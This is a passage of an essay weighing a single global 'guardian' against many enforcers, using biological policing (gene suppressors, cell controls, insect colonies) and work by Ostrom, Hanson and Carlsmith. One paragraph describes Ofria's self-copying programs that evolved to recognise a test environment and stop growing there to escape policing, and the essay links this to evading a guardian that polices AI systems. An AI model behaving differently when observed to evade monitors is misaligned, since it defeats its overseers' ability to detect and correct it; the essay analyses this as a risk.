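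The mitochondrion is good evidence that one partner in a union can become subordinate, but weaker evidence about what happens to the partner that starts the union, because it is unclear which one did. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) says that the archaeon-like cell either engulfed the bacterium or was invaded by it. If the bacterium invaded, it started the union and lost control, as Rainey fears people might. If the archaeon-like cell engulfed the bacterium, the partner that started the union ended up in control.

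Hochberg is calmer about the prospect. In the institute's announcement he calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But the stability he describes belongs to the whole, and Rainey points out in his essay that selection on a new whole favours traits that help the whole even when they harm the parts. Rainey thinks people today would be horrified by a merger with AI, while people born into one would be barely aware of what their ancestors had lost. The two biologists agree about the history and seem to differ mainly in whose standpoint they take.

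Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that both want people to steer the process so that it combines cooperation with human agency. The earlier transitions offer little encouragement that human agency would be preserved. If the success of bodies and bee colonies is a reason to recommend a guardian, then the precedents for humans are the cells and worker bees.

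### Whether the label matters

Supporters of a guardian can answer that it does not need to count as a transition. They want a way to stop harmful competition, and policing may work equally well in a whole that never reproduces.

They are right on the narrow point. In Scott Alexander's lake example, a fish farm owner who switches off his filter while the others keep theirs on gains $299 a month. A fine of $300 removes the gain if inspectors always catch him. If they catch him half the time, the fine has to exceed $598. The calculation is the same even though lakes do not reproduce. Policing works by changing the parts' incentives, so biological cases in which it restrains parts with different interests are still evidence that a guardian could do the same. These cases are evidence only about the mechanism, and the guardian would still have to detect offences and be willing to punish them.

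Policing works reliably in bodies and colonies, but this does not show that a guardian's policing would, because the mechanisms biologists find today have survived a long process of elimination. As an invented example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 colonies have a flaw in their policing that destroys one in ten of the flawed colonies every generation. The other 100 have no flaw, and the survivors of both kinds refill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. After fifty generations only about 4 per cent of the colonies have the flaw, so someone studying them then would find that policing nearly always works. Now suppose a single guardian has the same 90 per cent chance of such a flaw. If it has the flaw, its chance of lasting fifty generations is about one in 200, and there is no sounder guardian to replace it.

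Biology also gives no reason to expect that a guardian would look after the people under it. Bodies keep their cells supplied because bodies that failed to do so left fewer descendants. A guardian without descendants would have whatever aims its makers gave it, or whatever those aims became after years of retraining. Past transitions do not make a guardian likely to appear either, because natural selection, which spread bodies and colonies, cannot spread something that exists only once. Stewart himself thinks people would have to build it.

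Design and testing might replace selection to some extent. Engineers can try out rules in simulations and correct the faults they find, without waiting for whole societies to fail. But a guardian could face cheaters that do evolve. Rainey's magazine essay describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to police self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to eliminate mutants that multiplied faster than their parents, so he moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and measured its growth there. Before long, mutants evolved that recognised the test environment and stopped growing while they were in it. They were returned to the main population and took it over. Ofria then varied the test environment at random to make it harder to recognise, and mutants evolved bet-hedging strategies.

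These were very simple programs, and Ofria could see when his rule failed and write another. A guardian that policed replicating AI systems would face the same kind of evasion, but a single failure might be permanent.

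## The case for many enforcers instead of one

Some writers agree with Bostrom and Alexander that competition needs limits, but they would divide the job of setting them among many enforcers because a single guardian's failure might be permanent. The genes inside an animal are a biological precedent, since they restrain one another without a central authority.

### The parliament of genes

Most genes have an even chance of reaching any given offspring, so they can do better only by helping the body that carries them. Some genes raise their own odds instead. In several species of fruit fly, a gene on the X chromosome of some males kills the sperm that carry a Y. These males father mostly daughters, all of whom inherit the X. This harms each male's other genes, partly because he has fewer working sperm and partly because the population ends up with too many females, so the average daughter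 leaves fewer offspring than the average son.

In 1971 the American biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members follow their own interests but unite against any member that harms the rest. A mutation that silences a selfish gene can spread because it spares its carrier the damage that gene causes. Such a mutation could arise in almost any of thousands of other genes, while only a few genes benefit from the selfish gene's effects. Leigh called the few a "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth". Honeybee workers similarly share the task of restraining cheating, by eating one another's eggs.

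Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested the idea with equations and computer simulations, not with an experiment. Their basic model has a "trait distorter", a gene that pushes some trait away from what is best for the organism and reaches more of its offspring as a result. If the distorter reaches 75 per cent of a carrier's offspring instead of 50, but carriers have 20 per cent fewer offspring, it gets into 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 offspring for every 0.5 that an ordinary gene reaches, so it spreads. A suppressor then appears at another gene and reduces its carrier's offspring by 5 per cent whenever it has a distorter to silence. Losing 5 per cent is better than losing 20, so the suppressor spreads too. The silenced distorter reaches only half of its carriers' offspring, and those carriers still have 5 per cent fewer, so it dies out.

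In general, a suppressor spreads when it does less harm than it prevents. A distorter that harmed its carriers by only 3 per cent would survive in this example, so the model predicts a little persistent cheating. But distorters tend not to stay weak, because a stronger version reaches more offspring and replaces the weaker one, until the harm is large enough for a suppressor to spread. Stronger distorters also generally disappear faster once suppressors exist.

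The basic model assumes that a suppressor is always available. Scott and West therefore built a second set of models in which new distorters keep appearing in the cabal and suppressors follow later from the commonwealth. If only one distorter spreads at a time, the average distortion over a long period is approximately

k × θ/(1 − θ) × (rate of new distorters per gene)/(rate of new suppressors per gene)

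Here k is the distortion that one unsuppressed gene causes, and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. Scott and West estimate θ at about 0.04 for the genes in a woman that would gain from a surplus of daughters. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is about 4 per cent of k. Genome size makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

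The result is less secure for large cabals. When the cabal approached half the genome and each distorter needed its own suppressor, several distorters could spread at once, and the simulations produced more distortion than the formula predicted. Scott and West say that real cabals are usually much smaller. Their analysis leaves out selfish genes that spread without changing a trait, such as those that only copy themselves around the genome.

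Evidence from flies fits the theory fairly well. In most species with an X-linked gene that distorts the sex ratio, researchers have found suppressors on the Y or on other chromosomes. Populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distorters also have stronger suppression. Crossing two species can separate a distorter from its suppressor. The sex ratio of the hybrids then shifts sharply, revealing a conflict that suppression had hidden.

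The parliament of genes is incomplete as a political model. Scott and West define the organism's interest as that of the majority of its genes, so their theory rules out a majority oppressing a harmless minority, which can happen among people or states.

### Overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom did the best-known work on how people police one another without a single ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems. Economists had often assumed that such resources would be ruined unless they were privatized or put under state control. Ostrom found that some communities had managed them for centuries under their own rules while others had failed, and she derived eight design principles from the differences between them.

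Three of these concern enforcement. Monitors should be users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties should start low and rise with the seriousness and number of offences. In large systems, enforcement should have several layers, with small groups handling local matters and wider bodies handling matters between groups.

The irrigated farmland around Valencia in Spain shows how the principles work together. Farmers on two of its canals agreed on written rules in 1435. In dry periods, the farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn is ending would like a little more water, and the next farmer, waiting at the gate, would like to start early. Each stops the other from cheating with almost no extra effort, because both have to be there anyway. The farmers on each canal also elect an officer, and these officers form a water court, which hears disputes in public outside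 the cathedral on Thursdays. Ostrom thought low first penalties mattered because a heavy fine on someone who broke a rule in an emergency could turn that person against the rules altogether.

Valencia is good evidence that users can police a shared resource with little effort, but weaker evidence about a world without a guardian. The farmers knew one another, expected to meet again, and lived under rulers who kept the peace and recognised their court, whereas states have no comparable authority above them. Ostrom included such recognition by rulers among her principles.

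In a 2009 paper, Ostrom applied the approach to a global problem, climate change. She argued that cities, regions and countries should act without waiting for a worldwide treaty, and that many separate efforts would let people compare what worked. She saw these efforts as a supplement to global agreement.

### Objections to world government

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, worries more about what a world government would become. In *Will World Government Rot?* he grants that it could suppress war, set common standards and deal with problems such as global warming. But he warns that it would also be a single point of failure, and that without outside competition its politics could turn to internal quarrels and shutting out challengers.

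Hanson adds "rot" to these familiar objections. Software grows more tangled as it ages, so changing it costs more each year until someone discards it and writes a replacement. Legal systems also grow more complex and harder to change, and empires rise and fall. A biosphere, by contrast, keeps accumulating innovations, although the organisms in it age and die. Hanson leaves open whether global governance would resemble the biosphere or the organism.

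Some of his evidence falls short of showing rot. He cites research showing that older firms grow more slowly, which is not the same as decaying, and that a firm's risk of dying does not seem to depend on its age. His argument about replacement is stronger. Programs, firms and empires can all rot without stopping progress because others replace them, but nothing would be waiting to replace a world government.

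The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2005) that rival states also make totalitarianism less durable. He writes that totalitarian states last only if they solve the problem of succession. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences that weaken their commitment or fall dangerously behind. He therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger. The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, that people harmed by a world government could not leave for another country. The usual historical comparison, between divided Europe and unified China, concerns innovation more than tyranny.

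Hanson's later posts extend the worry from governments to cultures. Three hundred years ago, he writes in *Our Big Oops*, there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, which often faced war, famine and disease. When a culture's habits stopped working, its neighbours soon replaced it. Nations then absorbed these cultures, and a single elite culture now spans much of the world. Business practices and technology still vary and compete, so they keep improving, but shared norms hardly vary and cultures rarely die, so harmful norms can persist.

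Hanson's clearest example is low fertility. Small religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years, a rate that would multiply their numbers about 33,000 times in three centuries, and he expects groups like them to inherit a world with a shrinking population. His other examples, such as overregulation and rising mental illness, are more disputable because they have many possible causes.

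Bostrom fears that selection could remove leisure, art and even consciousness, while Hanson thinks that a culture free of selection will drift until it can no longer sustain itself. Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean only that a lineage persists. Some of the weaker selection he describes comes from fewer famines and wars. He admits that reviving poverty, war and disease would do severe harm, and that splitting the world into many insular groups would greatly slow innovation.

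Hanson does not reject strong government in every form, either. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he says he cannot think of a more promising remedy for cultural drift. But incompetence may have kept governments from suppressing competition, and futarchy would remove that protection. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes the case that worries him most, a futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself while pleasing its residents. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals, and humanity could shrink comfortably towards extinction.

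### One organism or several

Another argument against Alexander's gardener, from online discussion of his essay, uses an analogy with cancer. Evolution has never produced an immune system that reliably stops cancer, yet animals have survived for hundreds of millions of years because a tumour normally dies with its body and other bodies carry on much the same genes. If all animal life had formed one enormous organism, it might have had better defences than any ordinary animal and wasted nothing on fighting rivals, but the first cancer to defeat it would have ended animal life. On this view, several independent societies that share most of their values protect those values better than one society with excellent police.

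The strength of the argument depends on how failures spread. Suppose each society has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal failure every century and nobody resettles a lost society. The table gives the chance that at least one society survives for 10,000 years.

| How failures spread | One society | Ten societies |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure destroys only the society in which it occurs | 37% | 99% |
| A tenth of each society's risk comes from failures that strike all at once | 37% | 90% |
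| Any failure destroys every society | 37% | 0.004% |

Tyranny, stagnation and bad policy mostly belong in the first row, at least while borders hold. A pathogen that one country engineered and could not contain might belong in the last row, where every additional independent society makes things worse. Bostrom proposed global government partly to address dangers of this kind. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay responding to his proposal, argues that a global government would probably raise the total risk of catastrophe even if such dangers exist. That could be right if tyranny or error at the centre is likely enough, but nobody has good estimates of either risk.

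### Enforcers under competition

Bostrom claims that selection reappears one level up, and neither the parliament of genes nor the cancer argument rebuts this. Enforcers that compete with one another are still under pressure to drop any restraint that puts them at a disadvantage.

Suppose ten equal powers face a rule-breaker who will cause 100 units of losses, spread evenly among them, and stopping it would use up 30 units. As a group they should act, but none gains by acting alone, because it would lose 30 units to save itself 10. If they share the work, each loses 3 units instead of 10. A power that leaves the work to the other nine loses nothing, so it grows a little faster than they do.

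Genes avoid this problem because they share a body. If a suppressor lowers its carrier's fitness by 5 per cent but prevents a 20 per cent loss, selection can favour it without coordination across the genome. The farmer waiting at the gate in Valencia is in a similar position, since any stolen water would come out of his own turn. Enforcement by many works best when each breach mainly harms someone able to stop it. That is often true of an invasion, which threatens the neighbours first, but not of carbon emissions.

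The parliament and the cancer argument also depend on different conditions. Genes suppress one another reliably because they live or die together, whereas ten societies protect their values only if they can fail independently. Closer ties would give the societies more reason to police one another, but would also let a failure in one spread to the rest.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk given in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined which kinds of competition many powers could handle. Some contests leave everyone worse off than they could have been. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both prefer smaller arsenals. Credible agreements could end this waste because no party wants it, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will make such agreements easier. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate these cases clearly enough from the harder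 ones.

The harder cases concern what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values don't have to fall behind, because they can copy their rivals' strategies and differ only in how they use the resources in the end. Someone who wants people to be happy and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would gather resources in much the same way. They could also agree not to waste those resources.

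Carlsmith's counterexample is the locust, an agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake. It might burn everything in one galaxy to reach the next 1 per cent sooner. Neither the paperclip machine nor a humane society would do that, because both want to use the galaxy. Others cannot bargain the locust out of it, because it likes the waste. Good agents might also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, have fragile human bodies to protect, or stop to think about whether they are making a mistake.

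If only a narrow range of values has this advantage, a decentralised order could prevent just those values from gaining power and leave everyone else free. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such prevention. He also finds it frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him. The people in charge might use the same powers against harmless newcomers, or end growth and discovery. He doubts that anyone could do it reliably, because selection acts at many levels and keeps rewarding agents that come to value power for itself.

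Many enforcers can do this work without a guardian only if attackers have no lasting advantage over defenders. Otherwise, the first power to abandon restraint can defeat the others one at a time. One reader of the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, because attackers must send forces across enormous distances while the first arrival can fortify using few resources. The same reader acknowledged, as a major counterargument, that the most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack. Carlsmith is wary of how confident people are about this. Even a strong defence would not help against a weapon that destroyed everything, including the attacker.

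The other enforcers must also discover breaches in time to stop them. Suppose a power with a tenth of the world's strength secretly drops its restraints, and its strength relative to all the others combined then grows by 10 per cent a year. After five years it has only about 15 per cent of the total, and the others can still stop it easily. After 23 years it is as strong as all of them together. An advantage in attack also shortens the time for discovery. If attackers need only a third of the defenders' strength to win, the others have less than twelve years.

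Many enforcers can be more likely than one to detect a breach. If each of ten independent inspectors has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. An inspector who notices a breach still has to convince the others, however, and some breaches may escape all ten for the same reason. A program copied in secret, for example, produces no signal like the seismic waves that other countries can detect from an underground nuclear test.

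An alliance that could detect every serious breach and always acted together against it would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. It would differ from a guardian mainly in that its members could still outvote, correct or replace one another. To keep that ability, the members together would need to be strong enough to stop any one of them, including whichever one ran the inspections.

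## Did kinship or policing turn cells into bodies?

A guardian would have to rely on policing, because most people are strangers and no authority can make them close kin. Bodies are therefore a good precedent only if policing helped to create them. If shared descent removed the conflict among cells before policing arose, bodies show what clones can do together, which is little help in predicting how strangers would behave under a common authority. Biologists have argued about this since the 1980s, and much of the argument goes back to a short model by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank.

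### Frank's model of mutual policing

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how competition among parts comes to an end when a new whole forms. In his model, an individual's fitness is its share of what the group produces, multiplied by how much the group produces:

w = (z/Z) × (1 − Z)

Here z is the individual's competitiveness and Z is the average in its group. An individual twice as competitive as the average gets twice the average share, but competitiveness also lowers the group's output. Herders on a common pasture are in this position, since each gains by adding cattle but the extra cattle ruin the grass.

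The outcome depends on r, which in this model is an individual's relatedness to its whole group, itself included. In a group of N strangers r is 1/N, because each individual makes up that fraction of the group. If an individual becomes slightly more competitive, the group average rises by r times as much. Selection stops favouring further competitiveness when the gain in share equals the loss in output:

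(1 − r)/z = r/(1 − z), which gives z = 1 − r

Clones therefore do not compete. Four strangers reach a competitiveness of 0.75, which cuts their group's output, and each member's payoff, to a quarter of the level without competition. With two hundred strangers, the loss is 99.5 per cent.

Frank then lets individuals spend effort on policing. Writing a for an individual's effort, A for the group average and c for the cost of policing, fitness becomes

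w = [A − ca + (1 − A)(z/Z)] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

Policing divides a fraction A of the resources equally and leaves the rest open to competition. It also prevents the same fraction of the damage that competition causes.

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explains the result by considering a single policer in a population where nobody else polices. Take a group of four strangers in which one member polices with full effort, which reduces its own share by a tenth. The average effort in its group is then 0.25, so the competitiveness that still does harm falls from 0.75 to about 0.56, and output rises from 0.25 to about 0.44. The policer ends up with 0.39, less than the 0.44 that each of its three neighbours gets without policing. Policing still spreads, because individuals in all the other groups get only 0.25.

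The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of relatedness.

| Relatedness to the group | Fitness where nobody polices | Lone policer, cost 0.1 | Lone policer, cost 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Close relatives already restrain themselves, so a policer among them loses fitness but prevents little damage. A small amount of policing spreads when r < 1 − c, where r is relatedness and c measures the fitness a policer loses. Policing therefore spreads more easily when relatedness is low. Frank concluded in 1995 that self-restraint among kin "is not sufficient" to explain increasing social complexity, and that policing is required.

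Policing in this model blocks the rewards of competing without necessarily making anyone less competitive. If competing does not itself harm the individual, competitiveness rises to (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)] as policing becomes complete. For the four strangers, that is about 3.3. Without policing, any value above 1 would make the group's output negative, so a group that lost its policing would be worse off than one that never had any. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish that explodes when brought to the surface. If competing does harm the individual, competitiveness tends to fall again at high levels of policing, since most of the effort is wasted. If a guardian ever failed, the consequences would depend greatly on which version describes people better.

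Frank also found that small differences in resources produce large differences in policing. When the cost of policing is 0.1, members with 7.5 per cent more resources than average police twice as much as the average member, and members with 7.5 per cent less do not police at all. The strong gain no lasting advantage, because they spend their extra resources on policing until everyone's fitness is equal. Still, the result suggests that the strong tend to end up doing the policing even when everyone could take part.

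El Mouden, West and Gardner, in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, object that Frank's model lowers the cost of policing when selfishness dominates. A policer gives up a fraction of its share of the group's output, so in a group of 200 strangers, which produces almost nothing, it gives up almost nothing. Without this assumption, they find that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. A lone policer raises its own fitness by r(1 − r) before costs, so if policing has a fixed cost of 0.1, selection favours it only when r is between about 0.11 and 0.89. Policing could therefore begin in a group of eight strangers but not in a group of nine. So Frank's result probably holds for small groups of strangers, but it is much less secure for large ones, which a guardian would have to deal with.

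### How a body limits its cells

An animal's most basic protection against selfish cells is that its body grows from one cell. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, by contrast, cells feed singly and then gather, about 100,000 at a time, into a slug that turns into a stalk with spores on top. Only the spores reproduce. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) describes several studies that found strains that supply more than their share of the spores and leave the stalk to others. If an animal's body formed from unrelated cells, one lineage could likewise fill the ovaries and leave other lineages to make the muscle and gut. In a body grown from one cell, a cell's neighbours are its genetic copies, so displacing them brings no lasting gain. If a cheating mutation gets into an egg, every cell in the resulting body carries it, so there are no cooperators left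 to exploit.

Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. This separation keeps a mutant lineage in the skin or gut from spreading to the reproductive organs and entering the next generation, so a mutant that damages the body can gain only until the body dies. For this reason, Leo Buss saw the early germ line as a form of policing. Frank describes a hypothesis that it may have evolved in response to the threat of selfish variants in larger bodies. In the simplest animal embryos, molecules supplied by the mother control cell division, which leaves such variants little opportunity. Larger bodies needed cells that could go on dividing, and the separate germ line seems to have appeared at about the same time. Frank calls the hypothesis only one opinion. An early germ line cannot be essential to a body, since plants generally make their flowers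 late, from shoots that have also produced stems and leaves.

Other mechanisms limit cell division directly. A cell that escaped them could have about a billion descendants after thirty doublings. Mammals control division through overlapping mechanisms, so one mutation rarely disables them all. Mice and humans have roughly the same incidence of cancer, although a human body is far larger, lives much longer and needs many more divisions. The biologist Leonard Nunney attributed this to stricter controls that evolved in larger and longer-lived species.

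A cell with damaged DNA may also kill itself, a process called apoptosis. The protein p53, made by the gene *TP53*, helps to trigger it. Without p53, the cell could survive, pass its mutations to its descendants and collect more. Elephants have many copies of *TP53* where humans have one, and their cells kill themselves far more readily after DNA damage. This may be why elephants die of cancer less often than humans, despite being much larger.

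Tissue structure removes some of the mutant cells that do not die. Many tumour-promoting mutations in blood stem cells also make those cells more likely to turn into a type that no longer divides. Healthy stem cells then replace them, whereas a mutant that remained a stem cell could take over blood production. The sheets of cells that line organs sometimes squeeze out clumps of cancerous cells, which then lose the place where they could have kept growing.

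The immune system searches for and destroys any remaining tumour cells. A tumour it fails to recognise can grow until the body dies. In Tasmanian devils, whose immune genes vary little, a facial cancer spreads from one animal to another. Cancers sometimes get past all of these defences.

These mechanisms depend on kinship to different degrees. Growth from one cell works by making the cells kin. An early germ line would restrain unrelated cells just as well. Cell suicide can evolve only because the dying cell's relatives benefit, so this form of policing needs high relatedness, whereas the policing in Frank's model evolves when relatedness is low. A state could not rely on cell suicide's equivalent, because its citizens are mostly unrelated.

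### Which came first

Buss and John Maynard Smith disagreed about how much policing the first animals needed. Maynard Smith thought that growth from a single cell had largely solved the problem of competition among cells, because any differences among them would then have to come from new mutations, which he considered too rare to matter. Buss accepted that a single-cell start makes cells alike, but thought that new mutations were common enough to make cell lineages compete. In Frank's terms, they disagreed about how far relatedness (r) among a body's cells falls below 1.

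West and colleagues are close to Maynard Smith's view, based on comparisons of living groups. Animals, fungi, green plants, and red and brown algae all have obligate multicellularity, meaning that their cells cannot survive for generations alone, and in all of them daughter cells stay together after division. Groups that form by gathering, such as the slime moulds, can also have very high relatedness, but they have never gone beyond part-time multicellularity. West and colleagues conclude that policing played a limited role because there was little competition to police. They add that complete policing is hard to evolve, since each further increase tends to bring a smaller benefit, so selection often produces a moderate amount. Policing in the colonies of bees, ants and wasps is an important exception.

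Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, accept that kinship was key to multicellularity but argue that it is not enough, because mutation creates cheaters even among clones. In their model of a simple early animal, cells can turn cancerous, and selection can favour a mechanism that suppresses these cells, for instance by making them die, even though the mechanism carries a fitness penalty. It evolves across a wide range of mutation rates and fitness penalties. West and colleagues grant that mutation can cause conflict among cells, but think there is so little conflict that its effect on the whole body can be ignored.

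Body size may explain much of this disagreement. If one cell division in ten million produced a cheater, a body of 1,000 cells would need about 1,000 divisions, so roughly one such body in 10,000 would ever contain a cheater, and kinship alone could hold it together. A body of ten trillion cells would contain about a million cheaters. The first animals could therefore have begun with little policing and become large only as they acquired more of it.

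The evidence for both kinship and policing is incomplete. The comparison by West and colleagues shows that no obligate body arose without clonal growth. It does not show that clonal growth worked without policing, because the early forms are extinct. The model by Ågren and colleagues shows that policing could have spread in early animals, while the controls in modern animals show only that large bodies need them now. Kinship seems to have been necessary for the origin of bodies, and policing was probably necessary for large ones.

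### Partners that are not kin

Ågren and colleagues have a stronger case for transitions whose partners were never related. Kinship cannot explain cooperation between different genes in a genome or between a cell and the bacteria inside it. Sharing a body does not guarantee cooperation either, because a gene that harms its carriers can still spread through sexual reproduction, as sex-ratio distorters do in fruit flies. Transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, make up about half of the human genome. Biologists discovered one transposon, the P element, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s because it caused defects in the offspring of certain crosses. American populations of the fly evolved a way to silence it in less than forty years.

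The inheritance of organelles, a cell's working compartments, is a more complicated case. In most species today, mitochondria, which are organelles, come from only one parent. But early complex cells probably reproduced by fusing two cells of equal size, each with its own mitochondria. Ågren and colleagues model the conflict that could follow.

Some mitochondria in the model are killers, which destroy those of the other parent. A killer that meets passive mitochondria has the new cell to itself and so passes on twice as many copies. The fight also harms the cell, but if it reduces the cell's fitness by 30 per cent, the killer still scores 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, against 1 for a passive type that shares a cell. Killers spread whenever the fight reduces the cell's fitness by less than half. When two sets of killers meet, they destroy each other, and the new cell has almost no chance of surviving. The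 passive type still dies out, because mitochondria that meet killers die whether they fight or not, and in the end nearly every fusion fails.

A gene in the cell's nucleus can prevent this conflict by making cells of one mating type destroy the DNA in their own mitochondria around the time of fusion. The new cell loses some fitness but avoids the conflict. In the simulations, such a gene spread through the whole population and ended the conflict unless the destruction eliminated the cell's fitness entirely.

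In the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, whose two mating types produce sex cells of the same size, the newly fused cell similarly breaks down the DNA in one parent's chloroplasts within an hour of mating. The new cell gets its chloroplast genes from one parent and its mitochondria from the other, so selection may have settled the conflicts over chloroplasts and mitochondria independently.

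An older objection to this kind of explanation, from the Dutch geneticist Rolf Hoekstra, is that keeping lineages apart makes organelles less selfish only after many generations, so the cell that does it gets no immediate benefit. In the killer model, the cell benefits immediately because it avoids a fight in its own offspring. That answer works only if killers had already become common. Nobody can check whether they had, because modern species with sex cells of equal size all seem to inherit organelles from one parent. Other advantages may also have contributed.

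If the explanation is right, policing produced kinship here, because inheritance from one parent makes the organelles in a cell close kin. Inheritance from one parent also created a new conflict, since mitochondria that pass only through females gain nothing from males. In several plants, mitochondrial genes prevent the flowers from making pollen, and nuclear genes that restore pollen production have evolved. The monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus* rarely shows this sterility in nature, but crosses with a related species reveal it, just as crosses reveal the distorters in flies.

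The two sides also disagree about the bobtail squid, which keeps glowing bacteria in a light organ that hides its outline from below. Each young squid picks up its bacteria from the sea and removes those that do not glow. Ågren and colleagues write that this eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour, so policing alone can make partners as cooperative as the parts of one organism. West and colleagues list the same partnership among those that have not made a major transition, on the grounds that it has neither mutual dependence nor negligible conflict. If Ågren and colleagues are right, the squid is the closest biological analogy to a guardian, as one powerful partner restrains many unrelated weaker ones. The analogy is uncomfortable, because the squid evolved to keep bacteria that are useful to the squid.

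### What counts as enforcement

Part of the dispute is over the word "enforcement", which Ågren and colleagues use for any action that evolved, at least partly, to reduce selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance. Their definition covers punishment, but also rewards, leaving a bad partner for a better one, inheriting organelles from only one parent, and the suicide of damaged cells.

In *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020) agree that enforcement is central to cooperation but think broad definitions stretch the term too far. They argue that in ordinary language, enforcement means manipulating others by force, for one's own benefit and at the others' expense. They also want to distinguish cooperation obtained by harming a partner from cooperation obtained by helping it.

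Ågren, Davies and Foster replied that the everyday definition is so vague that it would include predators and parasites, and that they had defined their own term mathematically. They also think that helping and harming can have the same effect on the evolution of cooperation. For example, an animal can increase the proportion of useful bacteria in its gut by feeding them or by poisoning the others.

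The reply seems right for evolutionary biology, where a mechanism's result matters more than how it works. But for a guardian, how it works matters a great deal. People can reward good partners and leave bad ones without any central authority, so a survey that counts these responses as enforcement is not evidence that a central authority is needed. The broad definition also makes enforcement easier to find. If enforcement required one party to restrain another by force, cell suicide would not count, and bodies would look more like the product of kinship.

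### What follows for people

In a large society of strangers, relatedness (r) is close to zero, and Frank's model predicts almost unlimited competition unless something restrains it. People restrain it by choosing cooperative partners, returning favours, protecting their reputations and punishing offenders, according to Ågren and colleagues. None of these works by making people kin, so humans belong with the unrelated partners rather than with the cells of a body.

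If West and colleagues are right, bodies are not a precedent for a guardian, and its supporters have to rely on genomes, organelles and symbiotic bacteria. If Ågren and colleagues are right, bodies offer some support, but less than one might expect, because even the immune system, the part of a body most like a police force, depends on kinship. Immune cells descend from the same fertilised egg as the cells they inspect, so they normally have nothing to gain by abusing their power. A guardian would have no such tie to the people it policed.

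Policing among unrelated parties has also needed a shared interest. In another model by Ågren and colleagues, early genes compete inside a simple cell and can block one another's copying. Policing spreads even among unrelated genes, as long as it makes the cell work better. Without that benefit, it cannot spread at any degree of relatedness. People could build a guardian without waiting for selection to favour it, but they would still have to pay for it, and those who gained little from a safer world would have less reason to do so. The threat of a common catastrophe might give them a shared interest.

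Several kinds of evidence could narrow the dispute. Biologists know of no organism that forms by gathering unrelated cells, can no longer live as single cells, and depends on policing to stay together. Finding one would count heavily against West and colleagues. Comparing animals with their closest single-celled relatives could show which controls on division and cell death are older than the body itself, although some may first have served other purposes. Frank recommends slime moulds and social bacteria for experiments, because their cells live both singly and in groups. Researchers could start some groups from one cell and others from a mixture, disable a policing gene in half the groups of each kind, and measure how quickly cheaters spread over many generations.

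Comparing related species can also separate the effects of kinship and policing. Fig trees rely on wasps for pollination, and they can drop fruits in which a wasp has laid eggs without pollinating. In the fig species that drop such fruits most readily, more of the wasps carry pollen. Figs and wasps are not kin, so relatedness between them cannot explain the pattern. A similar comparison across related animals that measured how closely related each animal's cells are and how strongly they are policed would show how much policing adds once kinship is high.

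## How policing works in insect colonies

Biologists have already made this kind of comparison for ants, bees and wasps, whose species differ in how closely related a colony's workers are and how strictly they police one another. In honeybees, policing also stops when a colony loses its queen, so researchers can observe the same insects with and without it.

Most research on policing concerns workers that lay their own eggs. Honeybee workers cannot mate, so their eggs are unfertilised and develop into males. A colony can rear only so many males, so a worker's son takes the place of one that the queen or another worker would have produced.

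### Whose sons a worker should rear

A female bee has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A male has only one set, from his mother, and he passes all of it to every daughter.

Take any gene in a worker. She passes it to half of her sons, so her relatedness to a son is 0.5. There is an even chance that she got it from her mother, who passes it to half of her own sons, so a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Full sisters share all their father's genes and half their mother's, which gives 0.75. A sister passes on half of what they share, so relatedness to her son is 0.375. Half-sisters share only 0.25, and relatedness to a half-sister's son is 0.125. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

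1/8 + 1/(4n)

| Males the queen mated with | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

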